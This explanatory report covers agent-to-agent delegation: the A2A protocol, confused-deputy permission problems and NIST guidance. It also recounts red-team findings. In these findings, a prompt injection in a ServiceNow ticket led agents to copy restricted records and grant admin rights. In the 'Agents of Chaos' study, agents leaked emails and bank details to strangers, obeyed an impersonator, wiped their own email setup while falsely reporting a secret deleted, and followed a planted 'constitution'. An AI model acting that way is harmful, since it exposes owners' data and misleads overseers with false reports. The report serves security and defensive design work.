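According to BAE Systems' announcement in Seapower's *DARPA Selects BAE Systems to Advance Autonomy Software for Multi-Domain Mission Planning*, the software could add tasks against new targets to a plan with hundreds of missions in fractions of a second per target. The company also said the software had updated a plan in real time during a live exercise.

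The company did not say how good the new plans were, and speed alone does not show this, because a program that always picked provider A would also be fast. *COALESCE* notes that finding the best assignment for many tasks at once is in general NP-hard, which means that no one knows a method that is both exact and fast for every large case. Fitting one new task into an existing plan is easier, but the result may be worse than a fresh plan.

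BAE Systems received a further $6.5 million in August 2021 for the programme's second phase. The work was to include automatically finding available assets across domains and rapidly assessing the costs and benefits of using them. That assessment would distinguish A from B, but in 2021 it was still only planned. Shephard Media's *BAE Systems continues ACK work* reported that the programme would end with a full-scale demonstration in realistic conditions.

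It is unclear whether that demonstration took place. In April 2026, DARPA's web page still described the programme in the present tense and the bid and offer language as under investigation. The page lists no final results and no service that has adopted the software. Government agencies do not always update such pages, so the present tense is weak evidence that work on the programme continues.

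## The Agent2Agent protocol: tasks sent to agents that others run

Google released the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, in April 2025. It gave companies that run AI agents a simpler language than the one DARPA was still looking for, which would let commanders and suppliers exchange requests and offers. A requester can use A2A to send a task, follow its progress and collect what the provider produces. The project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026).

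In A2A, the requester picks an agent and sends it the task without bidding, as a manager could do under Smith's protocol when it already knew which node it wanted. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls the requesting agent the "client" and the providing agent the "server".

### Forty machines in one task

Suppose the security team's agent needs the network team's agent to contain the intrusion on 40 machines. It first reads the network agent's agent card, a file the network team publishes at a standard location on its domain. The card gives the agent's name and version, the credentials a caller needs and a list of skills. Each skill has a description and can include sample requests, such as "Isolate these machines from the network".

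The network team can digitally sign the card so callers can check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it. But a signature doesn't show that the agent does its job well. The specification describes skills as behaviours the agent is "likely to succeed at", and callers have only the network team's own estimate of that likelihood.

The security agent gets its credentials separately, for example from the company's login system, and includes them in every request. The network agent must check them each time. It then applies the network team's rules about what this caller may ask for. It can also show a fuller card to callers it recognises, with extra skills or limits on how often they may use them.

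Next, the security agent sends a message, which can contain text, files, links and structured data. The message might include a sentence asking for containment and a list of the 40 machines. The network agent can answer a simple question with a message, which ends the exchange. For a longer job, it creates a task with an identifier that both agents use from then on.

A task is always in one of these states:

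| State | Meaning | Possible use by the network agent |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The provider has acknowledged the task | It has the list but has not started |
| Working | The provider is carrying out the task | It is moving machines to a quarantined part of the network |
| Input required | The provider needs more information | It asks whether 12 machines can keep their access to the payroll server |
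| Authorisation required | The provider needs permission or credentials | It needs a manager's approval to cut off a finance server |
| Completed | The task finished successfully | It has isolated all 40 machines |
| Failed | The task ended with an error | A switch did not respond |
| Cancelled | The task stopped before completion | The security team withdrew the request |
| Rejected | The provider decided not to do the task | The network team has banned all changes until the pay run ends |

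Version 1.0 also has a ninth state for tasks whose status is unknown. The last four states in the table are final, and a provider must return an error if anyone sends another message to a task in one of them. If three of the machines are back online an hour later, the security agent has to start a new task, although it can refer to the old one.

The task has one state for all 40 machines, so the network agent cannot mark it completed for 28 and rejected for the other 12. The agent would have to ask about the 12 before finishing the task, or explain the split in its output. A requester that expects a dispute over some of the machines would do better to send them as a separate task.

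By default, the security agent's call does not return until the task ends or the network agent needs something. Ghumare considers this sensible for an answer that takes five seconds but bad for a job that takes 20 minutes, because the connection may time out. The security agent can instead ask for an immediate reply, then check the task's state at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or give the network agent an address to notify.

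If the connection drops, the security agent may miss some updates. The specification therefore warns developers not to rely on messages for critical information. If the network agent left 12 of the 40 machines online and mentioned it only in a progress message, the security team might believe that all 40 were isolated.

The information belongs in an artifact, the protocol's term for the output a provider attaches to a task. Here, the artifact could be a table listing when and how the network agent isolated each machine.

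That table would still be only the provider's report. In the specification's examples, the artifact is usually the thing the requester wanted, such as a weather report or an edited photograph. But the security team wanted a change to the network, and the network agent can mark the task as completed without any proof that the change happened, so the security agent would still have to check.

### What the requester cannot see

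The security agent never sees the network agent's instructions, memory, tools or reasoning. A2A's designers assumed that agents would come from different vendors and run on different software, so they made a protocol that needs no access to another agent's internals. In Ghumare's summary, the requester gets a card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through.

Providers have their own reasons to want this. The network team would not want to share its administrator passwords or a map of its defences whenever another team needed a machine disconnected. It can also replace its model or its firewall without making callers rewrite their software.

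The disadvantage is that the requester, unlike a supported commander in the US military, cannot inspect the plan and veto it if it is dangerous. If the security team wants to preserve evidence on the machines, its agent should ask at the start that nobody restart them. The network agent could also describe its plan and wait for a reply in the "input required" state, but the protocol does not require this.

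Agents often reach tools through a different standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives them a structured description of each tool's function, inputs and outputs. If the network team offered its switches through MCP, the security agent might call a function that shuts a port, but it would have to know which port each machine was using. Through A2A, it could ask the network agent to contain the machines. The network agent would then work out which ports to shut and might use MCP to shut them.

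The requester usually chooses the method when using MCP, whereas under A2A that choice is usually the provider's. In a talk reported by the Agentic AI Foundation, Giri Venkatesan of Solace called MCP "a tool contract, nothing more".

*Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, the project's introductory page, presents A2A as a way for agents to work together "as agents, not just as tools". The difference can be smaller in practice, because a developer could put an AI model behind an MCP function or a simple fixed program behind an agent card. The protocol also does not determine who controls the provider. The network team could block a call to its MCP tool, just as its agent could reject an A2A task.

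### Priority, refusal and cancellation

In A2A, the requester states the goal in its own words. The protocol has no separate field for a task's purpose, so the message includes the kind of explanation that mission command calls for only if its writer adds one. The provider chooses the method. The requester can list the output formats it accepts, but any other preference has to be stated in the request itself.

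A provider may reject a task at the start or after it has begun work, and it does not have to give a reason. The specification makes the message that accompanies a task's state optional, and *Package lf.a2a.v1*, Google Cloud's reference for version 1.0, does not mark it as required either.

The rules on explanations are stricter for problems with authorisation. A provider that needs authorisation must normally explain what it needs, and one that turns a caller away for lack of permission should indicate which permission is missing. A caller without the right permission may therefore get a better explanation than one whose task the provider considered and refused.

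An A2A provider can choose to explain why it is refusing a task and suggest an alternative, as American fire crews are expected to. It should make the suggestion before it rejects the task, because a rejected task accepts no more messages. If the network agent is willing to leave the 12 machines connected to the payroll server alone, it should offer this while the task is still open.

The protocol does more to help agents get approval from people. Suppose the network agent needs permission to cut off a finance server. It can contact its duty manager, or it can mark the task "authorisation required" and leave the security agent to arrange the approval. If the security agent is working for another agent, it can pass the request further up the chain. But A2A does not specify who may approve the request, so the approval could come from the security team's own manager, who would be a poor check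 on that team.

A request has no priority field. It consists of a message, some settings, an optional routing label and optional metadata, which can hold anything the two sides find useful. The security agent could write "urgent" in the metadata, but so could the payroll agent, and the network agent could ignore both. The closest thing to a ranking is the provider's freedom to limit how often each kind of caller can make requests. That would restrain a team that asks too often, but it would not identify which request matters most.

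A company could add priorities itself through an A2A extension, a set of extra rules that a provider lists on its card and can require callers to support. The executive above all three teams would still have to set the priorities, as an establishing authority does in the military.

A2A also has no procedure for referring a dispute to a third party. Every operation involves only one requester and one provider, so the network agent decides any dispute unless its controller has arranged something else.

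The two requesters might not know that they disagree. A provider must show callers only the tasks they are authorised to see, and must not reveal that any others exist. This makes sense when the callers are rival companies, but the payroll agent could have its request to keep 12 machines online rejected without learning that the security team had asked for the opposite. The network team can avoid this by giving both teams access to each other's tasks, and A2A lets several callers follow the same task.

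A requester has less power to cancel a task than Smith's managers had over their contractors. It can ask the provider to cancel, and the provider should try, but the task may already have finished or reached a stage that the provider cannot interrupt.

Suppose the network agent has isolated 25 machines when the security team discovers that the alert was false, and the security agent asks to cancel the task. If the cancellation succeeds, the task's state changes to "cancelled", which means only that the task stopped before completion. The 25 machines may still be offline, so the security agent would have to check and perhaps send a new task to reconnect them.

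The specification recommends audit trails for sensitive operations and logs of security events such as failed logins. If something goes wrong, these records could help investigators find out who asked for what. Who pays for the harm would still depend on the law and any contract between the parties.

### Eon's experience

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, published in August 2026, Rachel Neriya Schifter of Eon, a cloud data company, described Eon's use of the protocol. Eon's assistant, Buzz, answers questions in plain language using a company's cloud inventory, customer database, support desk and call transcripts. A root agent picks a specialist agent, passes it the question and puts together the reply.

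About 20 specialists run inside the same service as the root agent, which can reach them with an ordinary function call. Eon moved three kinds of specialist outside it:

- **A triage agent** holds credentials for Eon's production systems, which Buzz should not have. It also follows a different release schedule.
- **The "Eon agent"** looks after the tables, metrics and definitions that give a customer's data its meaning. Eon updates it when the data model changes.
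- **Customers' own agents** may run on software that Eon does not operate, and Eon will never see their code.

Eon could have written its own connection to each of the first two agents, but not to an agent it had never seen. That required a standard both sides could adopt without knowing about each other. With A2A, a customer's administrator enters the new agent's address and credentials. Buzz then reads the agent's card and can send the next question to that agent.

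According to Schifter, the card helped Eon more than any other part of the protocol. Buzz turns each card into a tool description, so the root agent chooses an outside agent much as it would choose a tool. The root agent relies heavily on the skills and sample questions that the outside agent's developers have written.

This gives those developers some influence over how much work their agent receives. An exaggerated card could attract questions that another specialist would answer better. Eon added a switch that can exclude an agent from automatic selection while still letting users request it by name. Eon also checks every address customers enter, because a malicious address could direct Buzz's requests to a private part of a network.

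Eon found that A2A had no standard place for the identity of the person asking. Two managers who ask how many active customers the company has may correctly get different answers, because the definition varies by team and region. Without the person's identity, the providing agent answers as if the question came from the service itself.

Eon's solution puts the user's identity into the identifier that groups related messages, so that the Eon agent reads the data catalogue with that user's access rights. This works because Eon wrote both agents. Version 1.0 of the protocol advises requesters not to create these identifiers themselves unless they understand how the provider will process them, so the method would be unreliable with an agent built by a customer.

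Microsoft (2026) describes a related difficulty from one of its engineering projects, where coordinating agents used A2A to work with specialists that kept no memory between requests. A specialist that had not seen the first question could make little sense of a follow-up, so the coordinating agents had to share the conversation history with it. The team had to compare three ways of doing this.

The biggest gap for Eon was provenance, the record of where an answer came from. In Schifter's example, an agent replies that tasks succeeded 41,203 times in a week. A colleague who sees only the number cannot check which data and which definition of success produced it. Eon wrote an extension that returns information about the data with the answer. The same problem could affect the network agent's list of isolated machines, because the security team would want to know how old the inventory behind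 it was.

Production use exposed three more problems, but Schifter says Eon would choose A2A again, mainly because a customer can add an agent to Buzz without waiting for Eon to release new code. She thinks Eon itself could have built the rest of the protocol, and "in a few places we effectively did".

Her account is useful because it details what did not work, though it appears on the website of the foundation that hosts the protocol. Eon's case is easier than the pay run because Buzz mostly asks for answers, and one person's answer rarely prevents someone else from getting theirs. Eon also controls Buzz and two of the three kinds of outside agent, so it can change both sides when they do not work together.

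### How widely companies use it

The protocol's maintainers report in *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) that more than 150 organisations back it and that it runs in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built support for it into their cloud services. The maintainers also say that ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP use it to connect work across their products.

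But a company can back a standard without sending many tasks through it. The number of tasks sent, especially between companies, would be better evidence. As noted earlier, Reid and colleagues had not yet seen an organisation use protocols in this way even between its own business functions. Their consultation could have missed some users, and the maintainers have an interest in reporting success. Both accounts could also be right if many companies have added support for the protocol to their products but few customers have built much with it.

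Some A2A users have not moved to version 1.0. Eon was still using version 0.3 in August 2026. Corti's service also implements version 0.3, according to *What is the A2A Protocol*, the company's page for developers who use its agents.

One cause of the delay may be the software kits that developers use to build A2A agents. The JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification, according to the second part of Ghumare's guide, the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*. The project has kits for six programming languages and does not release them all at the same time.

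The delay matters because version 1.0 changed the format of both cards and messages. If the security agent uses only version 0.3 and the network agent accepts only 1.0, the security agent gets an error, even though both agents support A2A. The network team can fix this by accepting both versions, but it must then maintain both.

Google donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, with Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding organisations. IBM merged its own Agent Communication Protocol into A2A that August. On 17 August 2026, the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation and also hosts MCP.

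The maintainers argue that neutral governance protects A2A from the constraints of a single vendor. That should reassure a company deciding whether to build on it, because a single owner could change the standard to suit its own products. But the foundation governs the standard, not the agents that use it. If a bank's agent and an insurer's agent both need the same provider at once, the foundation has no authority to decide which goes first.

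## Whose permissions a request carries

A2A requires a providing agent to check each requester's credentials, but the provider's controller decides what that requester may ask for. If the controller allows too much, the provider can use its own wider permissions to give a requester something the requester had no right to obtain directly. A program that does this is called a confused deputy.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

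*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept a statistics file in its own directory, recording which language features people used. To let it write this file, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.

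The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The customer did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy did not blame the code that wrote the output, because that code had been correct until the compiler received its extra permission. He also couldn't find a check that would fix the problem. Banning output to other directories would have blocked useful work, since customers sometimes had good reasons to send it there. A list of protected files would have needed a new entry whenever someone added a sensitive file.

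The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to tell the operating system which it was using. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between them. The compiler could then use the customer's authority to open the debugging file, and this would fail if the customer had named the billing file. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the command covered only file permissions.

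Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability to give. Hardy worked for Key Logic, which had built an operating system on this idea, so he was not a neutral judge of the solution, but his explanation of the accident holds regardless.

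### ServiceNow's agents

ServiceNow makes software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services. Its Now Assist agents can find and enlist each other when one of them cannot finish a task alone. In 2025 Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni showed that someone with few permissions could exploit this to see restricted records.

Costello traced the problem to three defaults:

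- Both of the language models that customers could choose for these agents supported discovery, the feature that lets agents find each other.
- Agents that a company deployed to the same chat channel joined the same team automatically, often without anyone at the company realising.
- Each agent became "discoverable" to its team when the company published it.

In one of Costello's tests, a user could create support tickets but not read other people's. An administrator asked an agent that categorises tickets to deal with this user's ticket, which contained a prompt injection (text that an AI model follows as an instruction, although its writer has no right to instruct it). The agent got a more powerful agent to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's own. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator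 rights and to email records out of the system.

By default, the agents ran with the permissions of whoever started the interaction. Here that was the administrator, who could read both tickets, so a check of the administrator's permissions would have passed. But the administrator had only asked for help categorising a ticket, and the request to copy the other one came from the user who wrote the text.

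ServiceNow told Costello that it intended the agents to behave this way, and it updated its documentation. Costello also called the behaviour expected and said it "isn't a bug in the AI", according to The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025). Customers could change the settings involved, but only if they knew about them.

He recommends that a person approve each action by any tool that can change records or send email. He also advises companies to put agents in separate teams, so that an agent that only reads tickets cannot reach one that changes them. However, approvals take up people's time, and separate teams stop some agents from asking a specialist for help.

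AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of attack, which gives it a reason to emphasise the danger. Costello's report describes his own tests and no attacks on real companies, but ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour.

### Three rules for one password reset

Suppose a help-desk agent is allowed to read tickets and comment on them. An accounts agent, run by another team, is allowed to do this and also to reset passwords and read payroll. Dana, an employee, is locked out of her account and has opened a ticket from her phone. The help-desk agent asks the accounts agent to reset her password.

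The accounts team could choose one of three rules for such requests:

| Rule | Reset Dana's password | Show the payroll |
|---|---|---|
| **Full permissions:** the provider does anything it is able to do | Yes | Yes |
| **Shared permissions:** the provider does only what both agents may do | No | No |
| **Entitlement check:** the provider uses its own permissions, but only for effects this requester is entitled to | Yes | No |

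Under the full-permissions rule, Dana gets her password, but the help-desk agent could also ask for everyone's salary. An attacker might be able to make it ask by putting a prompt injection in a ticket, without breaking into the accounts agent.

The shared-permissions rule protects payroll but leaves Dana locked out. It allows only actions that both the requester and the provider are permitted to take. Here, those are reading and commenting on tickets, which the help-desk agent could already do.

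*R* ∩ *P* contains only permissions in *R*, so the requester can never get anything done that it lacked permission to do itself. This defeats the purpose of asking a specialist that holds a permission the requester lacks. To make the reset possible, the company would have to let the help-desk agent reset passwords, which it created a separate accounts agent to avoid. The rule would also have stopped Tymshare's compiler from recording its statistics, assuming customers had no right to write to that file.

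Shared permissions work better when the specialist contributes skill. An agent that translates tickets needs no access beyond what the help-desk agent already has.

With an entitlement check, the accounts agent first checks that the help-desk agent may ask for this particular reset, then resets the password using its own permission. The help-desk agent never receives permission to reset passwords. Military support works similarly. The supporting commander gives the orders to the aircraft, and the establishing directive specifies what the supported commander may request.

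An article published by O'Reilly describes a longer chain, in which a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment and that agent asks a banking agent to transfer the money. Only the banking agent needs authority to move money. The bookkeeping agent checks that the payer is authorised, and the banking agent checks that the bookkeeping agent is authorised.

This keeps the bookkeeping agent away from the bank account, but if someone tricks it into requesting a false payment, the banking agent's check will still succeed. It would be safer for the banking agent to check the payer, the recipient and the amount as well.

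### What the provider has to check

The accounts agent first has to know who is asking. The help-desk agent's identity may not be enough, because the right to a reset depends on Dana. Eon had this problem with A2A, which gave it no standard place to identify the person behind a request. The ServiceNow case shows that even the correct name is not enough if someone else's text has changed the request. The accounts agent could therefore look up the ticket for itself and confirm that Dana opened it and that someone has verified her identity.

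The accounts team also needs a list of what each requester may ask for, separate from the list of what its own agent can do. For example, the help-desk agent might be allowed one reset per ticket, for the employee who opened it, unless that employee is an administrator.

The result of a request can also carry permissions. Suppose the help-desk agent is entitled to ask the accounts agent for password resets, and it requests one for Dana, who works in payroll. If the accounts agent replies with her new password, the help-desk agent could log in as Dana and read everyone's salary. The accounts agent should instead send Dana a reset link and tell the help-desk agent only that it has done so.

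Ordinary code should make the final decision. A language model can work out from the ticket which account Dana means, but text planted in the ticket might cause it to break a rule that exists only in its prompt. A fixed program can check the account, the ticket and the requester against the accounts team's list without following planted instructions.

This makes more work for the accounts team, which has to add an entry whenever another team needs something new. A strict list will also turn away some honest requests. For example, if Dana's phone is broken too, she cannot open a ticket, and a person will have to decide what to do.

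Another option is to use Hardy's capabilities. The accounts team's system could issue a token that permits one reset of Dana's account and nothing else, and the help-desk agent would include it in the request. The token would specify the reset and show that the requester is allowed to have it done. Google DeepMind has also proposed tokens for delegated tasks. The accounts team would still have to decide who receives a token, so it would make the same judgement earlier.

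### Six kinds of delegated permission

An agent often gets its permissions from a person who delegates some of their own. Ibrahim and Li (2026) distinguish six kinds of delegated permission in *Overlaying Governance*. The examples here use a hypothetical payroll clerk with an assistant agent.

| Kind | Limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | The assistant can do everything the clerk can |
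| Scoped | Certain actions or resources | It can read one department's payroll |
| Conditional | Only while a condition holds | It has access only from the company's network |
| Depth-bounded | A maximum number of onward delegations | It can pass the task to one more agent, which cannot pass it on |
| Temporal | A period of time | Its access ends after an hour |
| Group | Approval by several people | Two of three managers must agree |

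A single delegation can combine several of these limits. The clerk might let the assistant read one department's payroll for an hour and forbid it to pass the task on. ServiceNow's default was closer to full delegation, because the agents had all the administrator's permissions and only their tools limited what they could do.

Companies often handle delegation with OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application limited access to their data without sharing a password. The application receives a token that lists what it may do. Ibrahim and Li, who work at a Huawei research centre in Germany, object that a token's contents stay the same when circumstances change. They also say that OAuth was not designed for agents that delegate to other agents. Such delegation would require several tokens nested inside each other.

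One proposal is to keep a central record of who has delegated what to whom, which the system checks each time an agent tries to do something. Suppose a clerk gives an AI assistant access to the payroll, and the assistant shares that access with other agents. If the clerk then withdraws the assistant's access, the assistant immediately loses the ability to open the payroll, and so does any agent whose access depended on the assistant's.

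### Authority along a chain

Permission should not grow when one agent passes it to another. If the clerk lets the assistant read one department's payroll, the assistant cannot let a chart-drawing agent read the whole company's payroll. The O'Reilly article goes further and says a sub-agent should always receive fewer permissions than the agent above it.

This seems to rule out the entitlement check, because the accounts agent has more permissions than the help-desk agent that calls it. The article's own banking agent also has more authority than the bookkeeping agent.

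The password reset involves two separate chains of permission. The accounts team gave its agent permission to reset passwords. Dana's ticket gave the help-desk agent a reason to request one reset of Dana's password. The help-desk agent can pass on that request but cannot extend it to a second reset or to another person's password. The accounts agent's permission to carry out the reset came from the accounts team, not the help-desk agent, so passing on the request did not expand either agent's permissions.

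Recording more than the last sender also helps. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* distinguishes between an agent's owner, who can shut it down; its principal, on whose behalf it acts; and its delegator, who assigns it a task. These can be three different parties. In Dana's case, the help-desk agent assigned the reset, so a log that recorded only the delegator would leave her out.

Ibrahim and Li's system lets an agent use a resource only if a chain of valid delegations leads back to a person who may use that resource, and the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation.

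In one example, Alice has permission to view a project's documents and change its code. She delegates work to a planning agent, which asks a second agent, DocReader, to read the documents. One of them contains a malicious instruction to deploy the project's code. DocReader might try to follow it, but the system blocks the attempt because DocReader only has permission to read documents.

If the task also involves changing code, the planning agent can give a third agent permission to do that. The protection is then weaker, because DocReader could repeat the malicious instruction in its summary, and the planning agent might ask the third agent to carry it out. Each agent would be acting within its permissions, as happened at ServiceNow.

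The authors prove that the checks work as designed, provided the system meets certain conditions. If an agent can use a resource, then at least one person exists for whom all of the following are true:

1. The person may use the resource in that way.
2. A chain of valid delegations leads from the person to the agent.
3. The agent has an active session that covers the resource.

This is useful because an agent can never gain access that no person behind it has. But the proof requires only that one of those people has access. Suppose one agent works for both Alice and Bob, and Bob asks about a document that only Alice may see. The agent could apparently use Alice's delegation to pass the check while working for Bob, which is how Tymshare's compiler went wrong. The company could prevent this by giving Alice and Bob separate agents, or by checking whether the person who made the request may see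 the document.

The proof also doesn't guarantee that permissions narrow at every step. Time limits and other conditions carry over, because one expired link breaks the whole chain. But the three statements allow a sub-agent's session to cover more folders than the session of the agent above it, as long as Alice may see them all. Ibrahim and Li leave formalizing narrowing to future work, and note that what counts as a narrower permission depends on the field.

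They tested the system's speed on 13 sets of synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. On the largest, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 without the additions for agents. The additions increased the mean check time by a factor of up to 2.2, because a few checks in the larger sets were much slower. Recording a new delegation took a median of less than 10 milliseconds.

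A delay of that size hardly matters to an agent that may spend several seconds on each step. But the tests involved no AI agents or attacks, so they show that the checks add little delay but don't measure how much harm the checks prevent. The design also requires a central system that all the agents can reach and trust. A single company could build one for its help desk and accounts teams, but two companies would first have to agree on who runs it.

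### When to act, ask or stop

A fixed list of permissions may not settle every request. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that an agent may take without asking anyone. The agent asks when an action is at the envelope's boundary, and when an action is outside it, the agent must refer the decision to someone with authority or do nothing.

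An action is inside the envelope if it fits the task, is based on acceptable evidence, follows a permitted method and is within the agent's authority.

The main example is a request to rebook a business trip because a meeting has moved. The agent may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. It must use flight data less than 15 minutes old and the current version of the company's travel policy. It can then reserve a fare and draft a message to the traveller. If the trip is international, it has to get approval before changing anything.

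Armesto and Kolb say the agent should ask about a fare increase close to the limit, but their sample rules only tell it to act on increases up to 200 and seek approval above that. Under these rules, the agent would act on an increase of 195 without asking. A company that wants its agent to ask in such cases has to add a separate rule, for example one covering increases between 180 and 200.

They also describe a version for cases where the agent cannot be sure that all four conditions hold. The agent acts only if the probability that they all hold is high enough, and more serious actions require a higher probability. For instance, a company might require 80 per cent for a comment on a ticket and 99 per cent for a password reset. If the accounts agent was only 90 per cent sure which Dana had written the ticket, it could post a comment asking for her staff number but could not reset the password.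 This method depends on accurate probabilities, and a language model's estimate of its own certainty may be wrong.

Armesto and Kolb point out that an institution may allow two actions separately but forbid them together. In their example, someone may draft payments and approve them, but not both for the same payment. The accounts agent could face a similar problem. Changing the address that receives Dana's reset link and resetting her password are both routine requests, but a requester who obtains both can take over her account. A provider that judges each request alone would miss this, so it has to keep some record of what it has recently done.

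The paper contains no experiments. It proposes measuring how often agents act without authority and how often they ask a person when they don't need to, since an agent that refers every decision to a person is safe but useless. Both authors are executives at a company that develops related products.

### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on guidance for companies that need to identify agents and control their permissions. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public for advice in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Their questions included how an agent should prove its authority to take an action, how to handle agents that act on someone's behalf, and how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do.

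NIST drew on more than 600 responses for a blog post, which says that many of the problems have troubled identity systems for decades. Hardy's compiler is an example of such a problem.

In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles, which Booth wrote with colleagues at NIST and the research organisation MITRE. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

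NIST does not expect any single measure to stop a confused deputy. It calls for explicit delegation, minimal permissions, rules kept separate from the agent's decisions, and access checks that always give the same answer to the same request. This approach is similar to the entitlement check, in which the accounts team's list and a fixed program determine what the help-desk agent can have.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles, and it plans demonstrations and a practical guide. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.)

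The work may help least with agents from other companies. Booth and colleagues chose to begin with agents inside a single organisation, where both the agents and the systems they use are easier to see and control, and left external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial project. If the help-desk agent belonged to an outside contractor, the accounts team would still have to decide for itself how much of the agent's report about Dana to believe.

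## Experiments on AI agents that take requests from others

The accounts team can let a fixed program make the final decision on a password reset. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had no such program. Each agent's prompt named its owner, and the language model had to decide whose requests to carry out.

### Requests from people who were not the owner

The study ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions.

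Each agent also had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions, so the owner was its controller. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks sending the agents requests and looking for ways to break them.

A researcher with no authority over Doug and Mira, the two Claude agents, asked them to run commands, transfer files and disclose emails. They complied with most of these requests, even those with no obvious purpose. After another researcher said he was running out of time, Ash, one of the Kimi agents, sent him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the contents, Ash sent the full text of nine.

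Agents' refusals depended more on how a request looked than on who sent it. One agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted a fictional owner's Social Security number and bank details. When a stranger asked for the Social Security number directly, Jarvis refused. When he asked for the emails instead, Jarvis sent them with the number and bank details included. If Jarvis had checked what the stranger was entitled to see, it would have refused both requests, because he had no right to anything in the mailbox.

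Carrying out a request could also harm the owner without helping the requester. A researcher emailed Ash a made-up password, asked it to keep the password secret, and then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, but she kept asking, and it eventually offered to reset its whole email account. She approved this twice. Ash wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but its owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email company's website. He had to reinstall the email software by hand. Following the A2A protocol would not have exposed the false report, because the protocol requires no proof of completion.

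Other requests used up the owners' resources. About ten emails with large attachments put one owner's email server out of action. A researcher also told two agents to keep replying to each other. Nobody had set an end date, and the agents continued for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), but the owners paid for them. A requester who does not pay for the provider's time has little reason to limit a request.

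### What the agents refused

The agents also resisted some attacks. They would not forge the sender's address on an email, and they would not change bank details in stored emails, although one had the technical means. One agent refused to send other agents a message with hidden instructions.

Sometimes an agent noticed a deception in one place and missed it in another. A researcher changed their Discord name to that of Ash's owner. Ash saw that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, and Ash accepted the false identity, deleted its own memory files and let the researcher take over as administrator.

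Ash checked the permanent ID in only one of the two channels. A fixed program that compared IDs would have exposed the impostor in both. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's instructions, but warn that this is harder when an agent works across services without stable IDs.

The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which the agents resisted. These numbers don't give a failure rate, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not record every failed attempt. Several people had tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

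In one test, a researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, even though they ran on the same model and had the same owner, so a single attempt can prove little about how agents respond to such requests.

An agent's owner could still overrule a stranger. Ash had published the names of six researchers without their permission, and one of them used this to demand larger and larger concessions. Ash eventually agreed to leave the Discord server. More than an hour later, Ash's owner told it that the server was Ash's and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it to leave, and Ash stayed. But an owner can step in only if he knows what is happening, and in many of the other cases the owner found out after the damage was done or had to be told.

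The study's setup made harm more likely than it would be in a careful company. The agents had far wider access than most requests needed, and much of the software was unreliable. But the researchers mostly used ordinary conversation and needed no special technical skill. Those who wanted emails from Ash and Jarvis just claimed to be in a hurry.

### Requests from other agents

Most requesters in the study were people, but the agents sometimes influenced each other. Doug refused to move the file, then read Mira's account of complying and warned Mira that the same researcher was sending them both a series of similar requests. Mira agreed to stop and asked their owner which of them had been right.

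Doug's warning resembled the one that American fire supervisors must give the next crew after a refusal, but nobody had told Doug to give it. Doug could give the warning because the two agents shared a channel and an owner. An agent at another company would probably not have seen Mira's account.

Agents can also pass bad instructions to other agents. One researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and added "holidays" with special rules. On one of these holidays, Ash emailed another agent to try to make it shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

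Ash then sent the link to Jarvis without being asked. If Jarvis had adopted the constitution too, the researcher could have changed both agents' rules by editing one page. Jarvis might have had good reasons to trust Ash, but it could not have inferred from them who could edit the document.

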